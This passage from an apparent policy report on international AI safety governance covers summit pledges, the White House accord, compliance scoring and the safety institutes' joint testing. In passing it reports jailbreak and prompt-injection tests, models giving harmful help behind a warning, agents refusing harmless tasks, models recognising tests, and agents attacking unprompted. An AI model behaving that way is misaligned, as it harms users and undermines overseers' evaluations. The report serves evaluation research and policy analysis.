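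The commitment required very little of the United States, because the Pentagon had already stated in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons. China publishes much less about its nuclear command, so it is harder to judge how much it gave up. Neither side offered the other a way to check compliance. Asking to inspect the software in a rival's nuclear command system would be about as intrusive a request as one government could make of another. Biden left office two months after making the commitment.

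Trump and Xi went further in substance when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but left much less of a record. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

Without a text, the scope of the agreement is unclear, because Bessent described it in two different ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes. In the same interview, he said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

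The broad version of the promise would seem to cover the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles arriving too fast for a crew to react. Giving those up would be a real sacrifice. Under the narrow version, the two countries would give up almost nothing, since neither is known to have planned to let a machine start a war.

The Chinese account is even vaguer. Rediff (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted words are compatible with both of Bessent's versions but do not mention military decisions.

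Even a written version would need definitions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would count as "involved" under either of Bessent's versions.

### What Trump obtained from six companies

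A head of government can also ask companies at home for promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI). The accord is domestic, but it covers several of the companies that foreign governments would most like to bind.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". The single page provides for four layers of oversight:

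1. The company monitors what its models can do and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks whether that monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the whole arrangement.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This slightly understates the third layer. In May 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* identified only two prominent companies, Anthropic and G42, that had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they followed their own frameworks. An external auditor is therefore probably a new obligation for most of the six companies, and it goes further than the "if at all"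 wording agreed in Seoul.

The accord is weak on who does the auditing and what happens after a bad report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to hold back a dangerous model, though the Seoul companies did promise to do so in the extreme case.

The six were also the easier companies to persuade, since all had published a safety framework by March 2025. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting without signing, though both companies had signed at Seoul.

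The president had obtained the companies' signatures, but the accord had no deadlines, and nothing outsiders could check, until administration officials met the companies two months later, on 3 December. According to the White House list quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and they committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on board committees, saying that they "will aim to" have them review compliance by the same January date.

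The table applies the four questions to the main promises. The entries on cost are judgements.

| Promise | What the parties gave up | In writing? | Who checks? | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Nothing identifiable | Yes | Nobody | Further summits, with less attention to safety |
| Bletchley leaders' statement on testing, November 2023 | Some public money, most visibly Britain's | Yes, in the chair's words | Nobody | Britain built its institute; three of four developers had reportedly not given early access by April 2024 |
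| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | On paper, the freedom to build or release the riskiest models | Yes | Outside groups, unofficially | 12 of 20 companies had a framework by March 2025, and still 12 that November |
| Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Little for the United States; unclear for China | Yes, in each side's account | Nobody | Biden left office in January 2025 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Some secrecy, and the cost of audits | Yes, on one page | Auditors whom the companies hire | Officials and companies agreed on deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |
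| Trump and Xi on military decisions, November 2026 | Much or almost nothing, depending on the version | No | Nobody | An American official described it in two different ways |

### What compliance scores can show

The G7 Research Group and the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto have spent years measuring whether governments keep the promises their leaders make at summits. They select some of the promises from each summit and score each member on what it does before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise.

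Adding 1 to the average score and dividing by 2 gives a percentage, so +0.5 becomes 75%. This percentage is easy to misread. If every government started to carry out the promise but none finished, the average would be 0, which converts to 50%, even though none had kept it.

The Toronto groups score governments, but their method can also be applied to the Seoul companies. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen after the Paris deadline. It gave none of them more than a B−, gave six an F, and concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, summarizes the results as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short. Scoring these groups +1, 0 and −1 respectively gives an average of 0, or 50%.

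METR's list from around the same time gives a higher figure. If the 11 companies with a framework score +1, IBM and Samsung score 0 and the other seven score −1, the average is +0.2, or 60%. The Midas Project asked whether a company had done everything it promised, while METR only recorded whether a framework existed. The Midas grades are also one advocacy group's opinion of the documents' quality. Anyone quoting a summit's compliance rate should therefore say what counted as complying.

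AI companies have complied unevenly with other promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

The Toronto averages for the G7 and G20 have usually been well above 50%, but high scores may not mean that summits change much of what governments do. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained why in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states mostly obey their treaties without any threat of punishment, and had inferred that punishment matters little. Downs and his colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign. A government that expects no one to punish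 cheating will avoid agreements that would tempt it or its partners to cheat. It will sign ones that ask for little more than it would have done anyway, and comply with them almost perfectly.

They therefore wanted to know how deep an agreement is, meaning how much it changes what a state would otherwise have done. Suppose one government promises to publish a test report that it was already going to publish. It does so and scores +1. A second government promises to make its companies delay a powerful model by six months, and they delay it by four. That government scores 0, although its promise changed far more.

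By this standard, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are weak evidence of the Seoul summit's influence, since all three companies already had them. The nine frameworks that followed are better evidence, although some of those companies might have written one anyway. The Biden-Xi agreement is shallow, at least on the American side. If Trump and Xi meant only Bessent's narrow version, both can comply with their agreement indefinitely without changing any plans.

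Still, a shallow promise can become deeper if lawmakers write it into law. Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly build the companies' frameworks into reporting requirements, and Velasco and colleagues name the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as one initiative that has built on the summits' commitments. The White House accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. The objection by Downs and his colleagues is weaker when a promise becomes law, because a company that ignores a legal duty risks a penalty. But legislators would still have to make the promises binding, and the signatories of a voluntary pledge may hope that they never do.

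### Signs that a promise will come to nothing

A weak commitment is easiest to spot by its vague verb. At Bletchley, governments planned to "explore arrangements for skills exchange and secondments", which a single phone call could fulfil. A sherpa can test each sentence of a draft by asking what would show, a year later, that a government had broken it. The Bletchley plan to "work towards shared methodologies on testing" fails that test, but it would have passed if the leaders had instructed the British and American institutes to publish one common method for testing cyberattack skills before the Seoul summit. An intelligence agency might have objected to that version, which would have been a good reason to involve the leaders.

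A missing date seems nearly as bad, since company frameworks arrived in a rush around the deadline and then stopped. Dates are useful partly because journalists and watchdogs then know when to look. The Midas Project could publish its grades nine days after the Paris summit began because everybody knew when the frameworks were due.

Leaders should also name the person or body responsible for carrying out the commitment. Bessent was the main public source for the Shenzhen agreement, but a treasury secretary has no authority over the armed forces. If the two presidents wanted their militaries to act on the agreement, they would need to assign the work to defence ministry officials, and neither government announced that it had done so.

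Finally, the next host may have different priorities. The companies that made commitments in Seoul had promised to deliver their frameworks by the next summit, but its French organisers were focused on other matters. By then, the leaders who had obtained the promises could no longer follow up on them. Sunak had lost an election in July 2024, and South Korea's parliament had impeached his co-host, Yoon Suk Yeol, that December, suspending his powers. Instead, METR and the Midas Project counted the companies that had kept their promises, without a mandate from any government. A leader who expects to leave office, or to hand over to an indifferent host, can guard against this by assigning the follow-up in the text to a body that will still be meeting when the promise falls due.

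## Getting the work done in technical bodies

The network of AI safety institutes is one body that leaders could ask to follow up on a promise, because it has kept meeting and publishing since November 2024. Leaders called for it at Seoul, but ministers decided who would belong. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement, but according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), two American cabinet secretaries then confirmed that the last place would go to Kenya instead. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

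The network began with no procedure for admitting members or making decisions. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) described it in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* as a gathering of separate entities rather than an entity in its own right. Its output therefore depends heavily on which institutes offer to lead joint work. Three joint testing exercises show how the institutes have done this.

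### Why three institutes got different scores

The members began by asking whether several institutes could test the same model and get the same results. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a language model that Meta lets anyone download. They used benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. They knew that some were too easy to reveal much about a strong model, but they wanted to learn about testing rather than about Llama.

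The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that, on a benchmark of primary-school maths problems, the British team scored the model at 94.8%, the American team at 96.4% and Singapore's team at 89.9%. The three teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes of the gap. Their software picked the final answer out of the model's working in different ways, and they had given the model different amounts of space for that working. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so measurement error had lowered its first score by more than six points. The British and American scores still differed by more than their margins of error, so the teams had not removed every difference between their tests.

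On a reading test, by contrast, the gap arose because the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. The American team recorded a score of 82.7 out of 100, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain, though nobody had made a mistake. If governments had agreed to require extra safeguards for any model scoring 80 or more on such a test, American officials would have demanded them, while British and Singaporean officials would have let the same model through. If the test measured a dangerous ability, an institute would make the model look safer by putting less effort into testing it.

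The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages, but gave it worked examples only in English. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The English examples may have contributed to that gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### What native speakers found

The next exercise covered ten languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Swahili. The members translated about 6,000 prompts to test whether two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, and whether "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, would work on them. Singapore's institute ran the tests in every language. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the grades.

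*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Answers in other languages were generally a little less safe than those in English. The more useful result was that the automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese.

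Most often, the grader had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would require. The grader detected the warning and passed the answer, but the human reviewer thought the answer encouraged the user to go ahead.

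An institute working alone would have struggled to find such errors in ten languages. The reviewers also found faults in the questions themselves. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test respect for copyright in Canada, however well it was translated, because the copyright had expired there in 2016.

Britain's institute tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity tasks, including a set written in France. The members had learned from the Llama tests to agree on their prompts before starting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits that change with speeding up the review.

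### Moving from chatbots to agents

By July 2025 the members were testing agents and had revised their method again. They now used two automated graders instead of one and kept the graders' verdicts off the sheets where people recorded their own. Reviewers in the earlier round had asked for that separation, since a person who has seen a verdict may simply agree with it.

Agents did much worse than chatbots had. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other in the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Many of the failures were cases where an agent refused a harmless task or was unable to finish it, rather than cases of dangerous behaviour.

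The sample was also small, with each model attempting 156 tasks per language, once each. Chance can move a pass rate near 50% by about eight points in either direction at that sample size, so most of the differences between languages are too small to interpret. The disagreement between human reviewers and automated graders is harder to dismiss. It ranged from 15% to 36% across languages for the better grader and from 23% to 41% for the other. In the language where the better grader did worst, a government relying on it would have got a different verdict from a human reviewer's on more than a third of the tasks.

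The Canadian team found that agents carried out malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages less often in Farsi than in English. After reading the records, the team concluded that the agents were no more careful in Farsi, only worse at using the translated tools. The team expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office gave two models 119 hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. Doubling the limit on a model's output from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of words) yielded almost no extra successes, so other testers may not need the higher limit. The testers also looked at failed attempts on one of the two puzzle sets and found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Such faults could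 make a model look less capable than it is.

The published report's detailed results show that one model lost accuracy as testers increased the randomness of its answers, but the summary of findings mistakenly names the other model. Anyone who read only the summary would adjust the wrong one.

Agents in the exercise had often mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, so the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran a joint test on that problem. In mid-2026 the whole network completed its first guidance on best practice, for the independent evaluators who test models for companies and governments. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it covers how to make results comparable, including model settings and scoring, and how to keep logs and find bugs. The three institutes had run into these problems with Llama more than a year and a half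 earlier.

### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report answers the broader question of what all the published evidence shows when experts consider it together. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition under Yoshua Bengio, and Britain's institute provides the secretariat. Governments nominate an advisory panel whose members comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's arrangement stops a government from deleting a finding it dislikes. It also means no government has accepted the findings as its own, and the United States declined to back the report at all.

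The 2026 edition came out in February, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests had not ruled out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use. The institutes had already seen a small sign of this when an agent, asked to invent an identity, described the task as a simulation. Also in February, Chatham House reported scientists' warnings that real-world evidence of severe risks was increasing.

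The report is not allowed to recommend policy. Its writers can tell a minister how strong the evidence is that a safeguard works, but not whether to require it. Adan and colleagues think the institutes should similarly judge whether companies' safety measures work but let others decide how much risk is acceptable. Keeping policy recommendations out of the report probably helps experts from countries with very different policies agree on a text. But a minister who accepts every finding still has to get advice on what to do from somewhere else.

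### What technical bodies depend on

A testing institute needs money, and some have a much more secure supply than others. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* compared their funding in 2024:

- Britain's institute had over £100 million in initial investment, and the government had committed to maintaining its 2024–25 level of annual funding until 2030.
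- The American institute had $10 million for 2024–25, and Congress decided its funding year by year.
- Canada's had C$50 million over five years.
- The EU's AI Office started with €46.5 million from existing budgets.
- Singapore built its institute out of a research centre that had received a S$50 million grant in 2022.

These sums cover different periods and duties, so they are a poor basis for ranking the institutes. The AI Office, for example, also has to enforce the EU's AI Act. Still, the sums show which institutes could plan ahead. Canada's institute had only about C$10 million a year, less than its American counterpart, but it could offer researchers jobs lasting several years.

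Recruitment matters because few people know how to test these systems, and AI companies also want to hire them. Within 81 days of its founding, the British institute reported that its recruits had over 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. More than 100 days after its launch, the AI Office still had no chief scientist and no head of its AI safety unit, although its budget was far larger than the American institute's.

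The institutes also depend on companies to let them test models before release. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's director, told CSIS in 2024 that all the leading developers had agreed to work with it on such tests. These agreements were voluntary, and Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to cooperate if an institute will pass the results to other governments. Sharing results more widely within the network could therefore leave the institutes with fewer results.

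The joint exercises mostly avoided this problem because almost all the models they tested had open weights, so anyone could download and run them without the developer's permission. But the exercises provide little evidence about whether ten governments could jointly examine an unreleased model, which would be far more useful to them.

Finally, an institute needs a minister who supports it. The Centre for Future Generations credits Rishi Sunak's support with letting the British institute move quickly. If an institute has no basis in law, its work depends on the minister's continued interest. The American institute had no such basis in October 2024, when companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon asked Congress to provide one.

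### Whether the work has been steadier

Publication dates are a fair test of the claim that technical bodies work more steadily than summits. The table lists the main publications by the network or by its members acting together.

| Date | Publication | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Tests of Llama by three institutes | – |
| February 2025 | First results from tests in ten languages, and cybersecurity tests | 3 months |
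| June 2025 | Full report on the ten languages | 4 months |
| July 2025 | Tests of agents | 1 month |
| February 2026 | Principles that members agree on, with open questions | 7 months |
| June 2026 | Test of data leaks, by Singapore and South Korea only | 4 months |
| Mid-2026 | First guidance on best practice | A few weeks |

Judged by the length of the gaps, the technical body has been steadier than the AI summits. Its longest gap is seven months, while the gaps between summits have grown from six months to nine and then twelve, and the next will be sixteen.

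The record looks worse if only joint tests count. The network published three exercises in eight months, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found none in the next sixteen months. It was reasonable to write guidance after three rounds of testing, and the work by Singapore and South Korea shows that testing did not stop altogether. But the members have not yet published a joint exercise that applies their guidance.

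Summits also set some of the early deadlines. The three institutes hoped their work on Llama would inform discussion at the Paris summit, and the first results in ten languages came out on the day it opened. The members have since met alongside large AI research conferences, in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in mid-2026. These conferences happen every year regardless of who is in office, so they provide more dependable deadlines than summits, whose hosts may lose interest.

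Britain became the network's coordinator at the San Diego meeting, where the network took its present name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute undertook to turn what members had learned into more detailed guidance during 2026, and the network met that goal. After Seoul, members planned to agree on further practices, especially for testing agents.

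The United States has kept a good deal of influence despite missing the agent exercise. The testers used an American version of one of the hacking benchmarks. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, wrote that the consensus reached in San Diego reflected much of the institute's work. The network's guidance also builds on a NIST document. Slaughter found the same pattern among financial regulators, whose networks often spread one powerful member's methods. Experts may agree more easily than diplomats, but these experts also have national instructions. NIST promised that its institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

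### What a finding can change

The network's results bind nobody, so they have to work by persuasion. CSIS hoped that the institutes might influence AI companies the way America's car-safety agency influences carmakers. The agency crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings, and manufacturers advertise the good ones. AI companies might similarly compete to show that their models had passed an institute's tests.

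The network has not tried to create that kind of pressure. A buyer can look up a particular car's rating, but the reports on languages and agents identify the models only by letters. The early results in ten languages also came with a warning not to treat them as evidence that a system was safe to release. That caution is justified when the methods are this new, but it means no developer has gained or lost a customer because of its score. The car-safety agency can also order a recall, while most AI safety institutes have no comparable power.

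The EU's AI Office is the exception, since it both tests models and enforces a law. It could use a method from the network to decide whether a company had met its legal duties. Elsewhere, a method becomes binding only when a minister, a legislature or a company's contract requires it. The White House accord is an obvious place to add such a requirement, because it requires outside auditors but sets no common testing method for them.

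In a post published alongside the network's guidance, France's institute advises testers to ask first which decision a test will inform, who will make that decision and what result would change it. The joint exercises did not have to meet that standard because they were designed to improve later tests, but a test meant to inform ministers would have to meet it.

### Who is left out

In 2024, the organisers of the San Francisco meeting described the ten participants as the "initial" members. The list was unchanged in mid-2026. It includes no members from Latin America or South Asia, only Kenya from Africa, and no Chinese institute, although China has some of the world's most capable AI developers.

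In 2024, Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to admit the Chinese government, and proposed admitting Chinese universities, research groups or prominent individuals to a lower tier of membership. They thought only institutes with established intelligence-sharing ties should exchange methods for testing for threats to national security. The scientists' report has included China more easily, with a Chinese nominee on its advisory panel, perhaps because it relies on published evidence and contributors don't have to reveal how they test.

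Membership does not guarantee much control, however. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, another paper with Adan as first author, found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute reviewed answers in Kiswahili in one exercise. For the next, it wrote ten tasks about fraud, but others had set the scoring rules. There is no record of it running a model in either exercise.

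National wealth does not fully explain this, since Canada has no documented runs either, and the published records do not show whether the two institutes wanted a larger role. But the consequences for accuracy are worrying, because the automated graders in the agent exercise disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network had no Indian institute to check the Telugu and Hindi grades, and Kenya had little say over the graders that performed poorly in Kiswahili.

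Chatham House defends small groups on the grounds that others can later adopt what they work out, and the network has taken some steps to make that possible. Singapore's institute put the language prompts and its testing software online, so an institute in Brazil or Nigeria could repeat the tests without joining the network. Such testing need not be expensive. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes a Ugandan organisation, Sunbird AI, that designed and ran its own study of speech recognition with about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips.

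But a country that adopts a finished method also adopts its makers' view of what counts as harm. Chatham House's own warning about inequality in small gatherings applies here, as the paper's African cases show. In a study of fetal ultrasound led from Spain, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, but no African institution designed the evaluation or analysed its results. The study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the cost of hardware does not explain why African institutions were left out.

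As a remedy, the paper proposes that every participant in a joint exercise have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. That would probably slow the work down, because an institute running its first test will make mistakes that the British or Singaporean institute would avoid. But Singapore's own first score was six points too low, and its partners helped correct it within weeks.

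## Protecting technical work from fading attention and partisan backlash

Technical bodies have published more steadily than leaders have met, but this does not prove that they are safe from politics. Politicians can lose interest in AI safety or turn against it because they associate it with their opponents. The institutes have faced both dangers since early 2025.

### How attention rises and fades

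The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divided his issue-attention cycle, which describes Americans' concern about domestic problems, into five stages:

1. Conditions are bad and some experts are worried, but the public has barely noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms people. They are also euphoric about how quickly society can solve the problem, and politicians feel pressure to agree.
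3. People gradually realize what a solution would cost, including sacrifices by those who benefit from the present arrangement.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over.
5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the institutions that governments created during the alarm usually survive and often still have some effect.

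Leaders' interest in AI safety has followed a path similar to the one Downs described for the public. At Bletchley, Sunak expressed both alarm about AI and confidence that governments could keep people safe. By the Paris summit in February 2025, leaders could see what they might lose by being cautious. According to RUSI, Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI at the summit, and Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion fund for Europe.

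Attention was already well in decline by February 2026, when Abhishek Singh said that "the worst has not come true" in the years since Bletchley. He told Transformer that the New Delhi organisers still recognized the risks, and cited Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence of them. But two years without a disaster were weak evidence about systems that companies had yet to build, and five months after Singh's remark, AI agents carried out the first widely reported attack that nobody had told them to make.

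Downs thought an issue was prone to this cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if the arrangements behind it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting. AI safety arguably met all three conditions in 2025. The attack in July 2026 made it exciting in Downs's sense, and within about four months Trump had signed his accord with AI companies and the EU's leaders had discussed AI in Dublin. Attention can return faster than a government could build a testing institute from nothing, which is a good reason to keep one running when attention is low.

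Downs relied on his own impressions rather than data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea against 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Activity in almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where the years before and after the peak could be compared, activity was on average 66% higher afterward, which supports Downs's view that a problem keeps some of the attention it gained.

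But governments often replaced the bodies they had created. The study's tables imply about 970 replacements and 310 abolitions. Downs noted in 1972 that the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the War on Poverty, still existed. Another agency replaced it in 1975, and Congress abolished that agency in 1981.

The most likely threat to an AI institute is therefore being replaced by a body with a different job. Peters and Hogwood also warn that an organization can change its policy without changing its structure, as the US Army Corps of Engineers did with its environmental policy. So judging whether a technical body has really survived requires looking at the work it does.

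### The backlash in Paris

At the Paris summit, fading interest combined with open hostility. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, admits in his account for RUSI that he had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. He reports that organisations wanting to present new security threats or companies' safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city, while the newly published International AI Safety Report was given a back room. From the opening address onwards, speakers told delegates they could dismiss existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity, as science fiction.

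US Vice President JD Vance was blunter. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He argued that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* leads with his line that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". But *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him as adding that this did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window".

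Vance also promised to keep American AI free of "ideological bias" and to stop anyone from using it for "authoritarian censorship". This helps explain why the word "safety" became a liability. It had come to cover work on biased or false content as well as on biological weapons, and Republicans objected much more to the work on content.

According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American government declined to explain why, Law Gazette notes, but CSIS says it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the Americans had also insisted on leaving out existential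 risk, environmental harm and the United Nations.

Observers disagree about what the British refusal meant. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain may have been defending what it began at Bletchley, since it was still investing in its institute. Mando Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, treats the refusal as a prominent sign that Britain was abandoning AI safety to align itself with Washington. Britain said it wanted a text that dealt more seriously with security, which supports the first interpretation. The government's change to its institute a few days later is compatible with both.

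### What happened to each body

The government kept the institute but renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, describes security as protection against attackers and safety as protection against every kind of harm from AI, intended or not. She found that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and had distanced itself from phrases such as "unequal outcomes". The technology secretary at the time had questioned whether its staff should study bias, discrimination and freedom of expression.

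Rachovitsa concludes that the institute now deals only with security risks. This seems too strong. The institute did narrow its own research agenda, but it also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which in 2025 covered privacy and the labour market.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The old office defined AI's risks and offered guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The new one would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute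 Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look for foreign influence through rivals' AI systems. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed "under the guise of national security", CIO Dive reported.

Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the centre's core mission was continuing under a new name. Paulo Carvao (2025) thought the new name signalled a shift from reducing long-term risks to winning a race, because "language is never neutral". The centre's list of tasks mostly supports MacKenzie on weapons and cyberattacks. Carvao has the better case on everything else since, as Rachovitsa reports, NIST also told scientists who work with the centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

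A year later, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. A testing body that cannot publish may still help its own government, but it is much less useful to foreign partners or buyers of AI.

Political pressure also reached the institutes' network. Rachovitsa writes that Britain and the United States had proposed renaming it and the other members had refused. At San Diego in December 2025, they accepted a name without "safety" in it. The UK government announced the change on 9 December, saying it reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep up with the technology. That may be true, but given the earlier proposal, politics probably played a part too.

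The new name may have helped bring the Americans back after they missed the second and third joint exercises. But the network had also turned to automated testing, where NIST had plenty to contribute, so the name may not have been decisive.

Of the four bodies, only the International AI Safety Report still has "safety" in its name, and it is also the one the United States declined to back in 2026. The United States had been represented on the advisory panel for the previous edition. The name alone probably does not explain the decision, because the report also contains conclusions about risk, whereas the network now mostly publishes advice on measurement.

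| | British institute | American institute | Institutes' network | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name before | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI |
| Name after | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | International AI Safety Report, from the 2025 edition |
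| Mandate | Broad, including effects on society; then mainly security | Defining and reducing risks; then "demonstrable risks" and help for industry | Safety research, testing and guidance; then the science of measurement | Assessing evidence without recommending policy, throughout |
| Leadership | Interim director, Adam Beaumont, in December 2025 | Director Elizabeth Kelly left in February 2025 | American chair; then British coordinator | Yoshua Bengio throughout |
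| Budget and staff | Over £100 million at first, with steady annual funding promised until 2030 | $10 million a year; then about $15 million in 2026, partly borrowed | Members' own money and staff | British secretariat; about 100 experts, then slightly more |
| Published work | Joint tests before and after | Joint tests; then methods, and a reported order in June 2026 to stop publishing findings on frontier models | Three joint exercises by July 2025; then guidance | New editions in 2025 and 2026, the second without American backing |

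No government closed any of these bodies, roughly as Peters and Hogwood's figures would lead one to expect. But the AI summits also survived under new names, so survival alone does not show that technical bodies are better protected. The better evidence is that both institutes kept their work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, while the Paris organisers pushed such subjects out of the main programme. The institutes lost the work that politicians disliked most, particularly on discrimination and other social harms.

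### Research between American and Chinese experts

Some technical work has no government sponsor who could withdraw support. In the China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li claims that joint U.S.–China research on AI governance "intensified" after January 2025, while official cooperation collapsed.

Li's main example is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its participants have met twelve times since 2019, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of president. Foundations pay for it, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. The participants wrote a glossary of AI terms used in national security, with American and Chinese definitions side by side, and updated it in January 2026.

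The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series for leading AI scientists, have been held five times. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without human help. Eighty-eight people from 11 countries signed a list of safety research priorities in 2025 after a conference in Singapore.

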